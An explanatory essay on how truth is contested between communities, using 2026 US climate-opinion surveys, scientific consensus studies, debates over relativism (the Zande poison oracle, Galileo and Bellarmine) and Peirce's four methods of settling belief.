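# How truth is contested between communities, and how science reaches widely accepted claims

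## What people disagree about when they disagree about truth

People learn most of what they believe from other people, and different groups pass on different beliefs. A *contested claim* is a statement that one group treats as true and another rejects or doubts. Philosophers have long argued over whether one side of such a dispute must be mistaken, and whether any method of inquiry could give both sides good reasons to agree. Science, with its experiments and open criticism, is the usual candidate. The problem has recently become practical, because developers of AI systems must decide how a single system should answer people with opposing views.

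### One claim in several communities

Two surveys from 2026 differ on how many Americans think people are the main cause of global warming. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the climate communication centres of Yale and George Mason universities, reported that 59% of the 1,068 American adults surveyed in April attributed warming mostly to human activity and 27% mostly to natural changes in the environment. The Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), which surveyed 3,524 adults a month earlier, reported 48% and 22%. The margins of error are about three points and two points, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the eleven-point gap in the share who attributed warming mostly to human activity.

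Much of the gap between the two surveys seems to come from their questions. In *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a summary for the US National Center for Science Education (NCSE), Glenn Branch reports that the Yale and George Mason researchers asked people to assume that warming is happening and then name its cause. Even a person who doubts the warming can answer that question. Only 7% insisted that it isn't happening, and 6% gave some other answer. Pew asked whether warming is happening and what causes it in a single question. Respondents chose whichever of three statements came closest to their view, according to Branch's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*. 12% chose the statement that there is no solid evidence of warming, and another 17% were not sure.

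In the Yale and George Mason sample, 86% of people named one of the two causes, compared with 70% in Pew's. Among those who named one, 69% chose human activity in both surveys (59 out of 86, and 48 out of 70). The samples differ mainly in how many people did not name one of the two causes.

Two other polls from 2026 fit this reading. Gallup offered only the two causes, and 64% chose human activity while about a third chose natural changes, according to Branch's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*. The AP-NORC/EPIC survey also let people answer that humans and nature contributed about equally. Of the 74% who thought climate change was happening, 36% chose that answer and 54% attributed the change entirely or mostly to people, according to NCSE's *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population*. That 54% is about 40% of all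 adults, so the measured share of Americans who accept the claim ranged from roughly 40% to 64% within one year.

In an experiment, question format alone changed how many people appeared to accept human-caused climate change. *Do Americans Really Believe in Human-Caused Climate Change?* (Motta, 2018) describes a study that randomly assigned 7,019 adults to one of eight versions of the question. The versions differed in whether people chose among rival statements or rated their agreement with one, whether they saw a "don't know" option, and whether they first read a short text about the greenhouse effect. In a version in Pew's style, 50% of respondents and 29% of Republicans accepted that climate change is human-caused. With an agreement scale, the explanatory text and no "don't know" option, those figures were 71% and 61%.

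The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Do Most Americans Believe in Human-Caused Climate Change?* cautions that the sample did not represent the country, so the differences between versions are more informative than the levels. The researchers also did not test an instruction to assume that warming is happening, so the explanation of the Yale and George Mason figure is plausible but unproven. They suggested that Republicans may have found it harder to identify their party's stance without a list of rival positions to choose from.

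The American public divides most sharply by party over whether humans are causing climate change. Pew Research Center found that 75% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic accept human causation, compared with 21% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Another 9% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans attribute it to natural patterns. The gap on human causation has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016, and it is wider among people with more education. Among Democrats, acceptance rises from 63% of those with a high school diploma or less to 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, it stays near one in five at every level, and the better educated are more likely to favour natural causes. Republicans also differ by age, with about four in ten of those under 30 accepting human causation, compared with 8% of those aged 65 or over.

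Scientists who study the Earth answer very differently. For *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) invited 10,929 geoscientists at universities and research institutions to take a survey, and 2,780 responded. LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* reports that 91.1% of the 2,548 who answered the main question said the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity. Myers, Doran and colleagues also used publication records to identify 153 climate experts, and all but two of them (98.7%) agreed. All the experts with twenty or more climate papers in five years agreed.

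Three-quarters of the invited scientists never replied, and those with firm views may have been more likely to take part. But studies that count papers instead of people find similar agreement. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement in the peer-reviewed literature at 97% to 99.9%. Many Americans are unaware of this agreement. In the survey by Yale and George Mason, 54% thought most scientists believe warming is happening, and 25% thought scientists disagree a lot about it.

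A *community* is a group whose members learn their beliefs, and their standards for judging beliefs, largely from one another. Party supporters are a community in this sense, and so are climatologists. Climatologists learned from teachers and colleagues which instruments and journals to trust, much as party supporters learned which commentators to trust, and anyone who claims the two cases differ has to explain how.

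*Acceptance* means treating a claim as settled in thought and action, whether or not it is true. Accepting a claim is different from knowing that others accept it. When Većkalov and colleagues told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change, people's estimates of scientific agreement shifted by about half a standard deviation, but their own beliefs about climate change shifted by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

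*Consensus* is agreement on a claim by nearly all competent members of a community. Climate experts have a consensus by this definition, but Democrats don't, because only 75% of them agree. *Evidence* for a claim is any observation that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A neighbour's opinion can be evidence if the neighbour would probably have thought something else had the facts been different.

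### Four senses of "true for them"

The statement that human-caused warming is "true for climatologists and not true for many Republicans" could mean several things, and people easily switch from one meaning to another.

Calling a claim "true for" a group may mean only that the group believes it. Surveys can measure this, and it raises no puzzle about truth, since Democrats and Republicans can both accept that 37% of Republicans think warming is natural.

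Members of a group may have good reasons for a belief by the group's own *epistemic standards*, the rules by which a community decides what counts as a good reason. A European astronomer in 1400 who thought that the Sun circles the Earth had the support of the best authorities and could point out that nobody feels the ground move. The astronomer reasoned well by the standards of the day but was wrong. Similarly, someone who believes that the climate has always varied by itself, because every source they trust says so, may be faithfully following their community's standards.

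Or it may mean that the belief is useful there. Kahan argues in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that people form beliefs about climate change for two distinct purposes, to learn what science has found and to enjoy belonging to a group. Accuracy matters little for belonging, because one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the world's temperature but can lose that person friends. If Kahan is right, some answers to survey questions about the atmosphere partly express loyalty. That would fit the suggestion that Republicans answer differently when the party's position is harder to identify.

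The remaining sense of "true for them" is that the claim is true, and then it is hard to see what "for them" adds. If people have caused most of the warming since the nineteenth century, that is true even in places where nobody believes it. Relativists disagree, holding that truth, or at least justification, exists only relative to a community's standards. They have arguments for this view, and they need them, because relativism does not follow from the fact that communities believe different things, reason by different rules, or benefit from different opinions.

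### What it is for a claim to be true

Philosophers have given several accounts of what truth is. On the *correspondence* account, a statement is true when things are as it represents them. For example, whether people are the main cause of global warming depends on gases, sunlight and temperatures, not on anyone's opinion. This is close to what most people mean by "truth". Critics ask what it means for a sentence to "match" the world. They also point out that people cannot compare their beliefs directly with reality, only with observations that they have to interpret.

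*Pragmatist* accounts tie truth to inquiry and action. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with the opinion investigators would settle on if they carried inquiry far enough. William James connected it more closely with what proves good to believe in the long run. Both versions explain why people should care about truth, but both have difficulty with some cases. A false belief can greatly benefit the person who holds it. And a particular oak presumably had an exact number of leaves one morning ten thousand years ago, though no investigation, however long, would ever establish that number.

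On a simple *consensus* account, a statement is true because people agree on it. Hardly any philosopher defends this, since a government could then make a claim true by silencing everyone who denied it, and a unanimous community could never be mistaken. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for a time defended a more careful version, in which a statement is true if people would agree on it in free discussion under ideal conditions.

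The choice between these views of truth affects how much weight an agreement deserves. For someone who thinks of truth as correspondence, agreement among scientists is at most a sign of truth, and one has to ask how reliable it is. A follower of Peirce holds that the final agreement could not be false, but that today's could be. Even on Habermas's version, one must ask whether the actual discussion was close to free. On all three views, counting how many people agree is not enough to establish what is true. The figures of 48% of Americans and 98.7% of climate experts describe people, and they bear on the climate only through the reasons those people have.

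### Which disagreements an observation could bear on

Contested claims also differ in what it would take to settle them. The claim about the cause of warming is *empirical* because it concerns how things are, and observations count for or against it. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimated that the years 2016 to 2025 were on average 1.26 °C warmer than 1850 to 1900, and that human activity accounts for 1.24 °C of this (uncertainty range 1.0 to 1.5 °C). The total comes from temperature records, while the human share also depends on estimates of how strongly greenhouse gases, airborne particles and other influences heat or cool the planet. A best estimate of the human contribution below about 0.63 °C, half of the total, would have counted against the claim that people are the main cause.

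An *evaluative* claim is about what is good or what someone ought to do. An example is the claim that people alive today ought to pay more for energy to prevent harm to people not yet born. Observation can show how much more they would pay and how much harm they would prevent, but not how to weigh the cost against the harm prevented, so two people with identical forecasts can still disagree.

Other disputes are *verbal*, meaning that the parties agree about the facts but use a word differently. Suppose one person says that nine in ten climate scientists accept human causation and another says that practically all of them do. Both may have read the same survey by Myers and colleagues, but the first is counting every Earth scientist who answered, and the second only those who publish on the climate. They can resolve this without further observation by agreeing on whom to call a climate scientist,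 or by dropping the phrase and giving both numbers.

Many disputed claims are *mixed*, meaning that they combine a factual claim with a value judgment. Većkalov and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said that climate change is a crisis. Calling it a crisis is partly a prediction of harm, on which these authors have expertise. It is also a judgment that the harm is grave enough to demand urgent action, and an oceanographer has no special authority over a farmer on that question. Someone who rejects the claim might doubt the forecasts, accept them but care less about the outcome, or reserve the word "crisis" for sudden events. Observations bear only on the first of these disagreements, so it helps to separate the parts of a mixed claim before asking whether science could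 settle it.

### Agreement and the facts

Communities sometimes change their opinions. In a 2009 survey of Earth scientists, 47% of economic geologists, who study ores and fuels, accepted that humans cause climate change. By 2019 the figure was 84.1%, according to LSU. Acceptance among meteorologists rose from 64% to 91%. The gap between American political parties on this question stayed wide over much the same period.

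In Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, John Cook, who worked on the 2019 survey, interprets the geologists' shift as a sign that overwhelming evidence can prevail even over people's financial interests. He may well be right, but the two surveys did not follow the same individuals. The same percentages could have resulted if geologists had merely adopted their colleagues' views, or if an older generation had retired.

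To tell these explanations apart, we would have to know what the geologists would have believed if the facts had been different. If they would have agreed that the warming was natural had it been natural, their agreement depends on the facts. If they would still have blamed human activity because their colleagues did, it depends on their colleagues. The same test applies to Democrats, Republicans and climatologists. Can any procedure bring people who start with opposed beliefs to an agreement that depends on the facts rather than on group membership?

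## Whether truth or justification is relative to a community

A relativist would object to this question because it presupposes that the facts are the same for every group and that some ways of forming beliefs are better than others at finding them.

*Relativism about truth* is the view that a claim can be true for one community and false for another, with no further fact about which community is right. *Relativism about justification* is the view that evidence supports a belief only by some community's epistemic standards, and that no community's standards are more correct than another's. A relativist about justification can agree that an astronomer in 1400 who believed the Sun circled the Earth reasoned well by the standards of the day but was wrong, whereas a relativist about truth has to say that the belief was true for the astronomer.

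Both views go beyond the observation that standards differ. *Epistemic relativism* (Tanesini, 2017) distinguishes a descriptive reading, on which people hold themselves to different standards, from a normative one, on which a standard has authority over some groups but not others. An anthropologist can confirm the descriptive reading by living with people, but the normative reading needs an argument. Philosophers have tested it mainly on two examples, an African oracle and a seventeenth-century cardinal.

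### The poison oracle

In the late 1920s the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of southern Sudan, who put their most serious questions to a poison called *benge*. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes it as a strychnine-type poison from the root of a creeper, and the oracle as the highest authority in Zande matters. One person poured the poison into a fowl's beak while another asked the poison questions, and the bird's death or survival gave the answer. The museum says people held these sessions away from their homes to ensure secrecy and to avoid pollution and witchcraft.

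Evans-Pritchard reported that Azande blamed witchcraft for misfortunes such as failed groundnut crops, scarce game and illness, unless they had strong evidence of another cause, such as sorcery or incompetence. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), an essay on the philosophical dispute that followed, quotes his story of a boy who cut his toe on a tree stump. Evans-Pritchard told the boy that he had been careless. The boy agreed that the stump had grown there naturally, but said he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and would have seen this one if nobody had bewitched him. He added that most cuts close quickly, and his had festered.

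The Azande did not lose confidence in the oracle when it made mistakes. According to passages from Evans-Pritchard in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970), they saw that a failed prophecy needed explaining, but they explained it by witchcraft, sorcery or a broken taboo. Each failure therefore seemed to confirm another part of the same set of beliefs.

Evans-Pritchard thought it obvious that there are no witches. In a 1964 essay, the British philosopher Peter Winch objected to how Evans-Pritchard supported that opinion. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* interprets Winch as accepting that a European may disbelieve in witches, but rejecting the further claim that reality itself shows the scientific way of thinking to be the correct one. People can say what is real only in some language, with its own rules of use, and Winch thought nobody could step outside every language to check one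 against the world. He also thought that Azande consulted the oracle to decide what to do, and did not treat its answers as hypotheses.

Winch rejected relativism about truth, though he is often counted as a relativist. Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes him insisting that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent of them. Winch argued that outsiders had misunderstood what the Azande were doing. A magical rite for the crops might express an acceptance that life is exposed to misfortune, and in that case nobody should judge it as failed farming.

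This may be right about some of the rites, but it doesn't fit the boy with the cut toe. He gave reasons about stumps and how cuts heal to support a conclusion about what had caused his injury. Evans-Pritchard attributed the festering to dirt, since a cut in that place was impossible to keep clean. A dirty wound would probably fester with or without witchcraft, so the festering was little evidence of witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard's only explanation for why an alert boy hit the stump at all was that he had been "careless", which is about as hard to check as the boy's answer.

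Zande witchcraft also became the standard example for the claim that even logic varies between cultures. Azande believed that witchcraft passes down the male line and that examining a dead person's intestines can reveal it. The members of a clan are all related through the male line, so one positive result should make all of them witches. Evans-Pritchard reported that Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes how relativists took this to show that Azande followed a non-classical logic. One of these relativists was David Bloor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, he wanted to explain both the true and the false beliefs of scientists by social factors.

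Winch gave a simpler explanation, that the Azande had not contradicted themselves because they weren't interested in a general theory of who is a witch and left the question alone. They could also put an awkward result down to an illegitimate birth. Martin Hollis and Steven Lukes added that nobody could have understood the Azande without sharing a good deal of their logic. An interpreter has to assume that speakers aim at the truth and care about consistency, and Hollis called this common ground a "bridgehead", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*.

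### True for some and false for others

If truth is relative to a community, witchcraft could have caused the boy's injury for the Azande but not for Evans-Pritchard. The philosopher Harvey Siegel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that relativists can give "true for the Azande" a meaning stronger than "Azande believe it" and weaker than plain "true".

The oldest objection to relativism about truth is that it refutes itself. Protagoras, a Greek thinker of the fifth century BC, taught that things are, for each person, as they appear to that person. Plato replied that most people think this doctrine is false. Protagoras must accept their opinion as true under his own doctrine, and so must accept that the doctrine is false.

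As it stands, the argument fails. Protagoras has to grant only that his doctrine is false for his opponents, and he can add that it remains true for him. The philosopher Steven Hales has shown how a relativist can keep this consistent. He concedes that "everything is relative" contradicts itself, but argues that "everything that is true is relatively true" does not. But someone who argues for a view usually offers other people a reason to give up theirs, and a relativist who answers this way can't tell opponents that they have missed anything.

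A relativist could try to repair this with a stricter definition, on which a claim is true for people if they would believe it after reasoning well, by their own standards, with all the relevant information. People could then be wrong by their own standards, and those who share standards would have a reason to argue. But "relevant information" presumably means true information, and a consistent relativist has to treat its truth as relative too.

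### Pretzels and eclipses

Disputes about taste provide a better case for relative truth. Suppose Ann says pretzels are tasty and Ben says they aren't. They seem to disagree, yet neither seems mistaken. Philosophers call this a *faultless disagreement*.

The philosopher Max Kölbel presented and rejected a short proof that two people cannot disagree without one of them being mistaken. The proof assumes that a claim *p* is true exactly when *p*, and that believing something untrue is a mistake. Ann believes *p* and Ben believes not-*p*. If *p*, then not-*p* is untrue and Ben is mistaken. If not-*p*, then *p* is untrue and Ann is mistaken. Either way, one of them is mistaken.

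An easy solution is to say that Ann means "tasty to me" and Ben means "not tasty to me". Both are then right, but they no longer disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one is hungry and the other isn't. Kölbel instead changes the assumption about mistakes, so that people are mistaken only if they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective.

In a related proposal, the American philosopher John MacFarlane holds that Ann and Ben are arguing about a single claim, that pretzels are tasty. He argues that this claim is true or false only relative to a *context of assessment*, which includes the standards of whoever is judging it. If Carla overhears Ann's remark, whether it is true for Carla depends on Carla's taste, not Ann's. This gives "true for" a meaning of the kind Siegel thought relativists could not supply.

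Suppose one astronomer says that a total eclipse will darken Luxor on 2 August 2027 and another says it will come a day later. The date depends on where the Moon's shadow falls, and nobody's standards affect that. The proof applies unchanged, so at least one astronomer is mistaken. Kölbel accepts this, because he allows faultless disagreement only in matters he calls discretionary.

*Fear of relativism* (Wright, 2008) lists other kinds of claim for which philosophers have proposed relative truth, including statements about what might be the case, relative to the assessor's information, and statements about an open future, relative to the time of assessment. Even the proposal about the future would not make the mistaken astronomer right, because both astronomers are judging at the same time, and a few days after the eclipse the answer will be the same for everyone.

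MacFarlane's proposal makes relative truth intelligible, but anyone who applies it to witchcraft or global warming still has to show that those disputes resemble the one about pretzels. They look much more like the one about the eclipse, because whatever made the toe fester and the planet warm would have been the same even if every Zande and every climatologist had grown up with different standards.

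### Galileo and the cardinal

Relativism about justification is harder to dismiss than relativism about truth, because it is compatible with the facts being the same for every community. Its best-known example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Roberto Bellarmine. Galileo had used his telescope to find thousands of unknown stars, the phases of Venus and four moons of Jupiter, and he sided with Copernicus, who held that the Earth moves around the Sun. Bellarmine warned Galileo not to promote the theory. In a letter of 1615, he cited Solomon's words in the Bible that the Sun rises, sets and hurries back to where it rises.

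MacFarlane says in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* that the story of Bellarmine refusing to look through the telescope is apocryphal. The example is better without the story, because it then has Galileo and Bellarmine drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty asked what makes Scripture a bad source of evidence about the heavens. People today separate scientific evidence from religious belief, but Rorty argued that this separation only became standard after Galileo's side had won, so nobody could appeal to it at the time. He saw no difference in kind between this dispute and the one between Kerensky and Lenin over the future of Russia in 1917. Paul Boghossian, a critic of relativism, turned Rorty's remarks into an explicit argument in the book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). In outline it runs:

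1. Every defence of a set of epistemic standards uses those same standards.
2. Different communities have different sets.
3. No neutral fact makes one set more correct than another.
4. So a belief has justification only relative to a set of standards.

Boghossian credits Galileo with three basic principles, which both he and MacFarlane call Observation, Deduction and Induction. In normal conditions people may believe what they see, believe what obviously follows from their justified beliefs, and generalise from what they have observed often enough. Bellarmine also relied on Revelation, the principle that the Bible justifies some beliefs, including some about the heavens. If Galileo had asked him to defend it, he could have replied that the Bible states that it is reliable, and Galileo would have dismissed this. But Galileo could only have defended Induction by generalising from its past successes,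 and Observation by using his eyes.

### Does circular support make all standards equal?

It is hard to deny that everyone's most basic standards have only circular support, so this can't count against anybody's in particular. Boghossian thinks people may rely on their basic standards by default until they meet a real challenge, by which he means a coherent rival system with different basic principles and an impressive record in the actual world. If people needed a non-circular defence first, nobody would have a justified belief about anything. That would be a reason for general scepticism, and it would undermine relativism too, since relativists also have to argue from some standards.

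Some circular defences also give more support than others. A community that checks its rain forecasts against the rain is using its eyes and memory to test a method that depends on them, but the forecasts could still fail the check. The oracle's users explained each failure by witchcraft or taboo, so no failure could count against the oracle itself. A test that a method would pass whether or not it worked is no evidence that it works. A committed defender of the oracle could reply that this is a European rule about evidence, which would leave the original dispute unresolved. But the Azande did think that failures needed explaining, which weakens this reply.

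### Did Bellarmine have different standards?

Boghossian's main reply disputes the premise that communities have different sets of standards. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible and to check whether it was cloudy. He expected the Bible to contain the same words the next day, and he used logic to work out what it implied. If he trusted his eyes about clouds but overruled them about planets for no reason, his standards were incoherent. If he had a reason, it was presumably ordinary evidence that the Bible is the word of God. In that case, Revelation rested on principles he shared with Galileo, and they could have argued about whether the evidence was good.

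MacFarlane thinks this reply proves too much, because it would also make Galileo's standards incoherent, and nobody concludes that they were. Observation and Induction sometimes conflict, as when someone dismisses a strange sight as an illusion because it goes against long experience. None of these principles is decisive on its own, so people weigh them against one another. Bellarmine could have weighed Revelation in the same way, for example by asking for more observations before he accepted a generalisation that went against the Bible.

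In *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, Kusch argues that Boghossian also has the history wrong, because Galileo and Bellarmine both accepted Revelation. Both believed that the Bible is the word of God, that readers must reinterpret a passage when a proof about nature contradicts its literal sense, and that the Bible prevails on questions that proof cannot settle. They also agreed that Copernicus's theory fitted the appearances very well and that nobody had yet proved it.

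Bellarmine and Galileo disagreed about claims that were unproved but might one day be proved. Bellarmine held that the Church should treat such a claim as false if it contradicted the literal text of Scripture, though astronomers could still use it as a convenient fiction. Galileo wanted the Church to suspend judgment. Bellarmine probably also doubted that anyone could ever prove how the heavens are arranged.

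Kusch doesn't conclude from this overlap that the two men shared one system. For him, two systems differ fundamentally if it is hard to imagine a rational supporter of one persuading a rational supporter of the other, and if switching would feel like a revolution in thought. Each man's views on proof, the authority of Aristotle and how to read Scripture fit together, and Kusch thinks neither could have given the other a rational argument that would have changed his mind. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) also argue that Boghossian misrepresents the symmetry between the two men.

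Kusch has the better account of the history, but it helps the relativist less than he suggests. The difficulty of persuading someone doesn't show that neither side had the better reasons. The agreement he documents also includes a rule about what should happen if new evidence came in. In 1838 the astronomer Friedrich Bessel measured a tiny yearly shift in the apparent position of a star, as one would expect if the Earth moves. Bellarmine might not have called that a proof, but it bears on his dispute with Galileo by a rule that both accepted. No measurement could bear in the same way on whether Russia ought to have redistributed its land, so the two disputes differ in kind, which is the sort of difference Rorty could not see.

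### From "nobody can prove it" to "there is no fact"

The premise that no neutral fact ranks the standards does not follow from the other two. Two witnesses may both be unable to show that their memories are reliable without relying on memory, even though one has a good memory and the other a bad one. Getting from circularity to relativism requires the further assumption that if some standards were correct, people could find out which by careful reflection.

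Boghossian accepts that addition, which is why he takes the argument seriously. MacFarlane rejects it for any principle definite enough to be useful. To apply Observation, people have to know when their eyes are reliable, and psychologists have found that viewers can miss large changes in a scene. To apply Induction, they have to know how many cases are enough, and sometimes one or two will do. They learn both by investigating the world. Anyone who thinks that standards can be better or worse in ways that reflection doesn't reveal can accept all the circularity and still reject relativism.

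MacFarlane also describes a milder relativism that he thinks Boghossian has no good answer to. On this view, what people should conclude from evidence depends on their *priors*, the probabilities they gave to claims before seeing the evidence. Bellarmine was nearly certain that the Bible was literally true, so he needed stronger evidence than Galileo did before giving up an Earth-centred universe. Given their priors, Bellarmine was no less justified than Galileo. But the two would still share a rule for changing their minds, so the same observations could move both in the same direction.

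Rorty didn't think all beliefs are equally good, and he rejected the label "relativist". He called his position "ethnocentrism" because he thought people can justify a belief only to their peers, by their own society's procedures. Boghossian and other critics see no real difference between this and relativism. Few would disagree with Rorty if he means only that everyone has to start from their own standards. But if he means that a belief is justified whenever one's peers accept it, a community could make its beliefs justified by expelling everyone who objects.

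Philosophers also dispute whether relativism about justification makes sense at all. Boghossian had taken the relativist to mean "according to the standards I accept, Galileo's observations support Copernicus." That is an ordinary fact about a set of standards, and Bellarmine could agree with it. Wright replied that judging by a standard is different from judging what the standard requires. A relativist can assert outright that the observations support Copernicus, and add that this assertion is true only relatively. As Boghossian spells out in his answer to Wright, the same statement would then be true as assessed by Galileo and false as assessed by Bellarmine, with no further fact about which assessment is correct. Wright's reply shows that a relativist can state the view without turning it into a report about standards, but it doesn't show that talk of evidence works like talk of pretzels.

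### Arguing without neutral ground

These objections don't refute the descriptive claim that communities use different standards. A person who grew up with other teachers might sincerely reject what now seems a good reason. It is also hard to show that one set of standards is better without relying on some of those standards. Many people like relativism because it seems to stop powerful societies from looking down on others. But Boghossian points out that if standards bind only the community that holds them, the oppressed can't criticise the powerful either.

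In most actual disputes, however, the two sides need only standards that both already accept, not standards that are neutral between all possible communities. Democrats and Republicans read thermometers the same way and expect the future to resemble the past. They differ mainly over whom to trust about the climate, as Galileo and Bellarmine differed over how far to trust the literal text of Scripture. Both sides can check whether a source's earlier forecasts came true, unless one side also distrusts the people who keep the temperature records. Then they have to look for something more basic that they agree on.

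None of this guarantees that they will look for it. Peirce thought that people who notice other communities holding different beliefs just as confidently will come to doubt beliefs that rest only on their own community's say-so.

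## Peirce's four ways of settling belief and the case for science

In *The Fixation of Belief*, an 1877 essay for *Popular Science Monthly*, Peirce derived this prediction from an account of belief and doubt. A belief is a habit that shapes what a person does when the occasion arises. Doubt is an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and Peirce called this struggle *inquiry*. Inquiry starts when someone begins to doubt and stops when they are sure again.

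Peirce concluded that the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion. Even people who say they want a true opinion are completely satisfied by a firm belief that is false, he argued, because everyone thinks their own beliefs are true. He could therefore compare methods of forming beliefs without first assuming scientific standards, by asking only whether each method could end its users' doubts for good.

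On this account, an argument can also start from any premises that the people involved do not actually doubt, even if someone could question them.

### Four methods

The simplest method is *tenacity*, which means picking an answer, repeating it to oneself and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce refused to call people who use this method irrational, since they don't set out to be rational and may live happily. The method fails because they meet others who think differently and eventually come to think those opinions are as good as their own. The problem then becomes "how to fix belief, not in the individual merely, but in the community".

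Under the method of *authority*, the state or another institution chooses the belief. It teaches that belief to the young, keeps people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise, and frightens or kills dissenters. Peirce thought this method far better than tenacity, and perhaps the best one for most of humanity. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people notice that other countries and other centuries have held very different doctrines, and that they believe what they do only because of how they happened to grow up.

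People who reach that point may discuss questions freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Peirce called this the *a priori* method, and his main example was metaphysics. Plato thought it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Peirce pointed out that someone else might prefer Kepler's idea that the spheres fit around the regular solids. Such preferences resemble tastes, and philosophers had swung between materialist and spiritual systems since the earliest times. Peirce also doubted that this method was much freer than the method of authority, because upbringing shapes what seems reasonable even where no government interferes.

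Peirce therefore wanted a method in which "some external permanency", something that thinking does not affect, would determine what people believe. He identified this method with science, which assumes that there are real things whose characters do not depend on anyone's opinion, and that these things affect the senses according to regular laws. People's sensations differ because their relations to the things differ, but anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the same conclusion. The permanency also has to be public, so Peirce regarded a revelation that reaches only one person as another form of tenacity.

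Peirce added that science is the only one of the four methods that people can follow well or badly. A government cannot misapply the method of authority, because the only test of what that method requires is what the government thinks. When scientists misapply their method, they find out by investigating further.

### The argument and its weak points

Peirce's argument has four premises:

1. People who learn that others hold a contrary belief with as much right come to doubt their own.
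2. Tenacity, authority and the a priori method rest on human causes, such as will, power and taste, which vary between people and groups.
3. Only a method governed by something that nobody's thinking affects can bring everyone to the same conclusion.
4. Science is such a method.

If all four are true, only science can permanently settle belief in a community whose members know about other communities.

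However, many people encounter disagreement without doubting their own beliefs. Democrats and Republicans know that the other party disagrees with them about the climate, and the gap has not closed. Morgan, in *What is, according to Peirce, the method of science?*, gives the example of someone who works carefully through an arithmetic problem and may reasonably stay confident after hearing that a friend got a different answer. Morgan also reports the philosopher Cheryl Misak's objection that an authority could teach its subjects that every contrary belief is false.

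Misak's solution is to count a state of mind as a belief only if it is sensitive to evidence. By that definition, tenacity and authority cannot settle belief, because they do not produce beliefs. Morgan defends the definition by treating a belief as a set of expectations. Someone who believes that a piece of clay is soft expects it to change shape when squeezed, and squeezing it may show otherwise. But people can explain away failed expectations, as the Azande did with their poison oracle, and it would be odd to say that the Azande did not believe in witchcraft.

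Peirce's text suggests a better version of the premise. He wrote that some people really doubt a belief once they see that it depends on "any circumstance extraneous to the facts". The person with the arithmetic problem need not worry, because the working explains the answer. A partisan who realised they would have held the opposite view if they had grown up next door should worry. Many partisans probably think only the other side's opinions have causes of that kind. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about when people have good reason to doubt than as a prediction that they will doubt.

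Authority can also last much longer than Peirce's argument suggests. He admitted that only geological epochs outlast some organised faiths, and that their creeds change too slowly for one person to notice. Morgan cites the philosopher Murray Murphey, who thought a completely authoritarian state was a real possibility. If such a state governed the whole world, nobody would meet a rival doctrine. Japan's rulers came fairly close to this within one country by banning Christianity from 1614 to 1873, but in 1865 villagers near Nagasaki told a French priest that their families had practised it in secret for more than two centuries. A world state with modern surveillance might suppress rival beliefs more effectively, and Peirce's argument doesn't rule that out.

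Human causes of belief might also be the same for everyone. Peirce suggested that natural selection could favour pleasant illusions on subjects with no practical importance. If everybody had the same illusion, no community would hold the contrary belief, and opinion would be permanently settled on something false. If the only standard were settling opinion, this would be a complete success. Near the end of the essay, however, Peirce appealed to a different standard, saying that people wish their opinions "to coincide with the fact" and that only science gives them a reason to expect this. Hauptli (2014), in notes for a philosophy course, points out the tension between the two standards. They agree only for people who ask where their beliefs came from, since it is hard to stay sure of a belief if you think its causes have nothing to do with the facts.

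The remaining difficulty is that science assumes the reality it appeals to. Peirce accepted that he could not use the method to prove its own assumption, and gave four replies:

- Investigation may not prove that there are real things, but it never leads to the opposite conclusion, so practising the method does not make people doubt it.
- Two conflicting propositions would not bother anybody who didn't already think there was one thing for them to match.
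- Everybody uses the scientific method on a great many subjects, and stops only where they do not know how to apply it.
- Scientific investigation has had "the most wonderful triumphs in the way of settling opinion".

The claim that the method and its assumption stay in harmony is weak, because Azande could have said the same of their oracle. The point about conflicting propositions shows that people assume a reality when they disagree, but not that they are right to assume it. The triumphs of science are a matter of history, but Hauptli asks whether they show that science produces true beliefs or only settled ones. The most useful reply is that everybody already uses the method, as Bellarmine did when he checked the weather, so an opponent can ask them why it should not settle their other beliefs too.

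### Truth as the opinion that inquiry would reach

In a sequel, *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce based an account of truth on his confidence in eventual agreement. He held that an idea's meaning lies in the practical effects that people conceive its object to have. Calling a thing hard, for instance, means that many other substances will not scratch it. He argued that the practical difference between a true belief and a false one shows up in what happens when people investigate.

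Peirce's main example was the speed of light. One investigator might measure it from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another by Fizeau's method of sending light between the teeth of a spinning wheel, and another with Foucault's rotating mirror. Their results may differ at first but converge as each improves the method. Fizeau's figure of 1849 was about 5% too high, and Foucault's of 1862 was within 1% of the modern value. Peirce generalised from such cases and defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as whatever that opinion represents.

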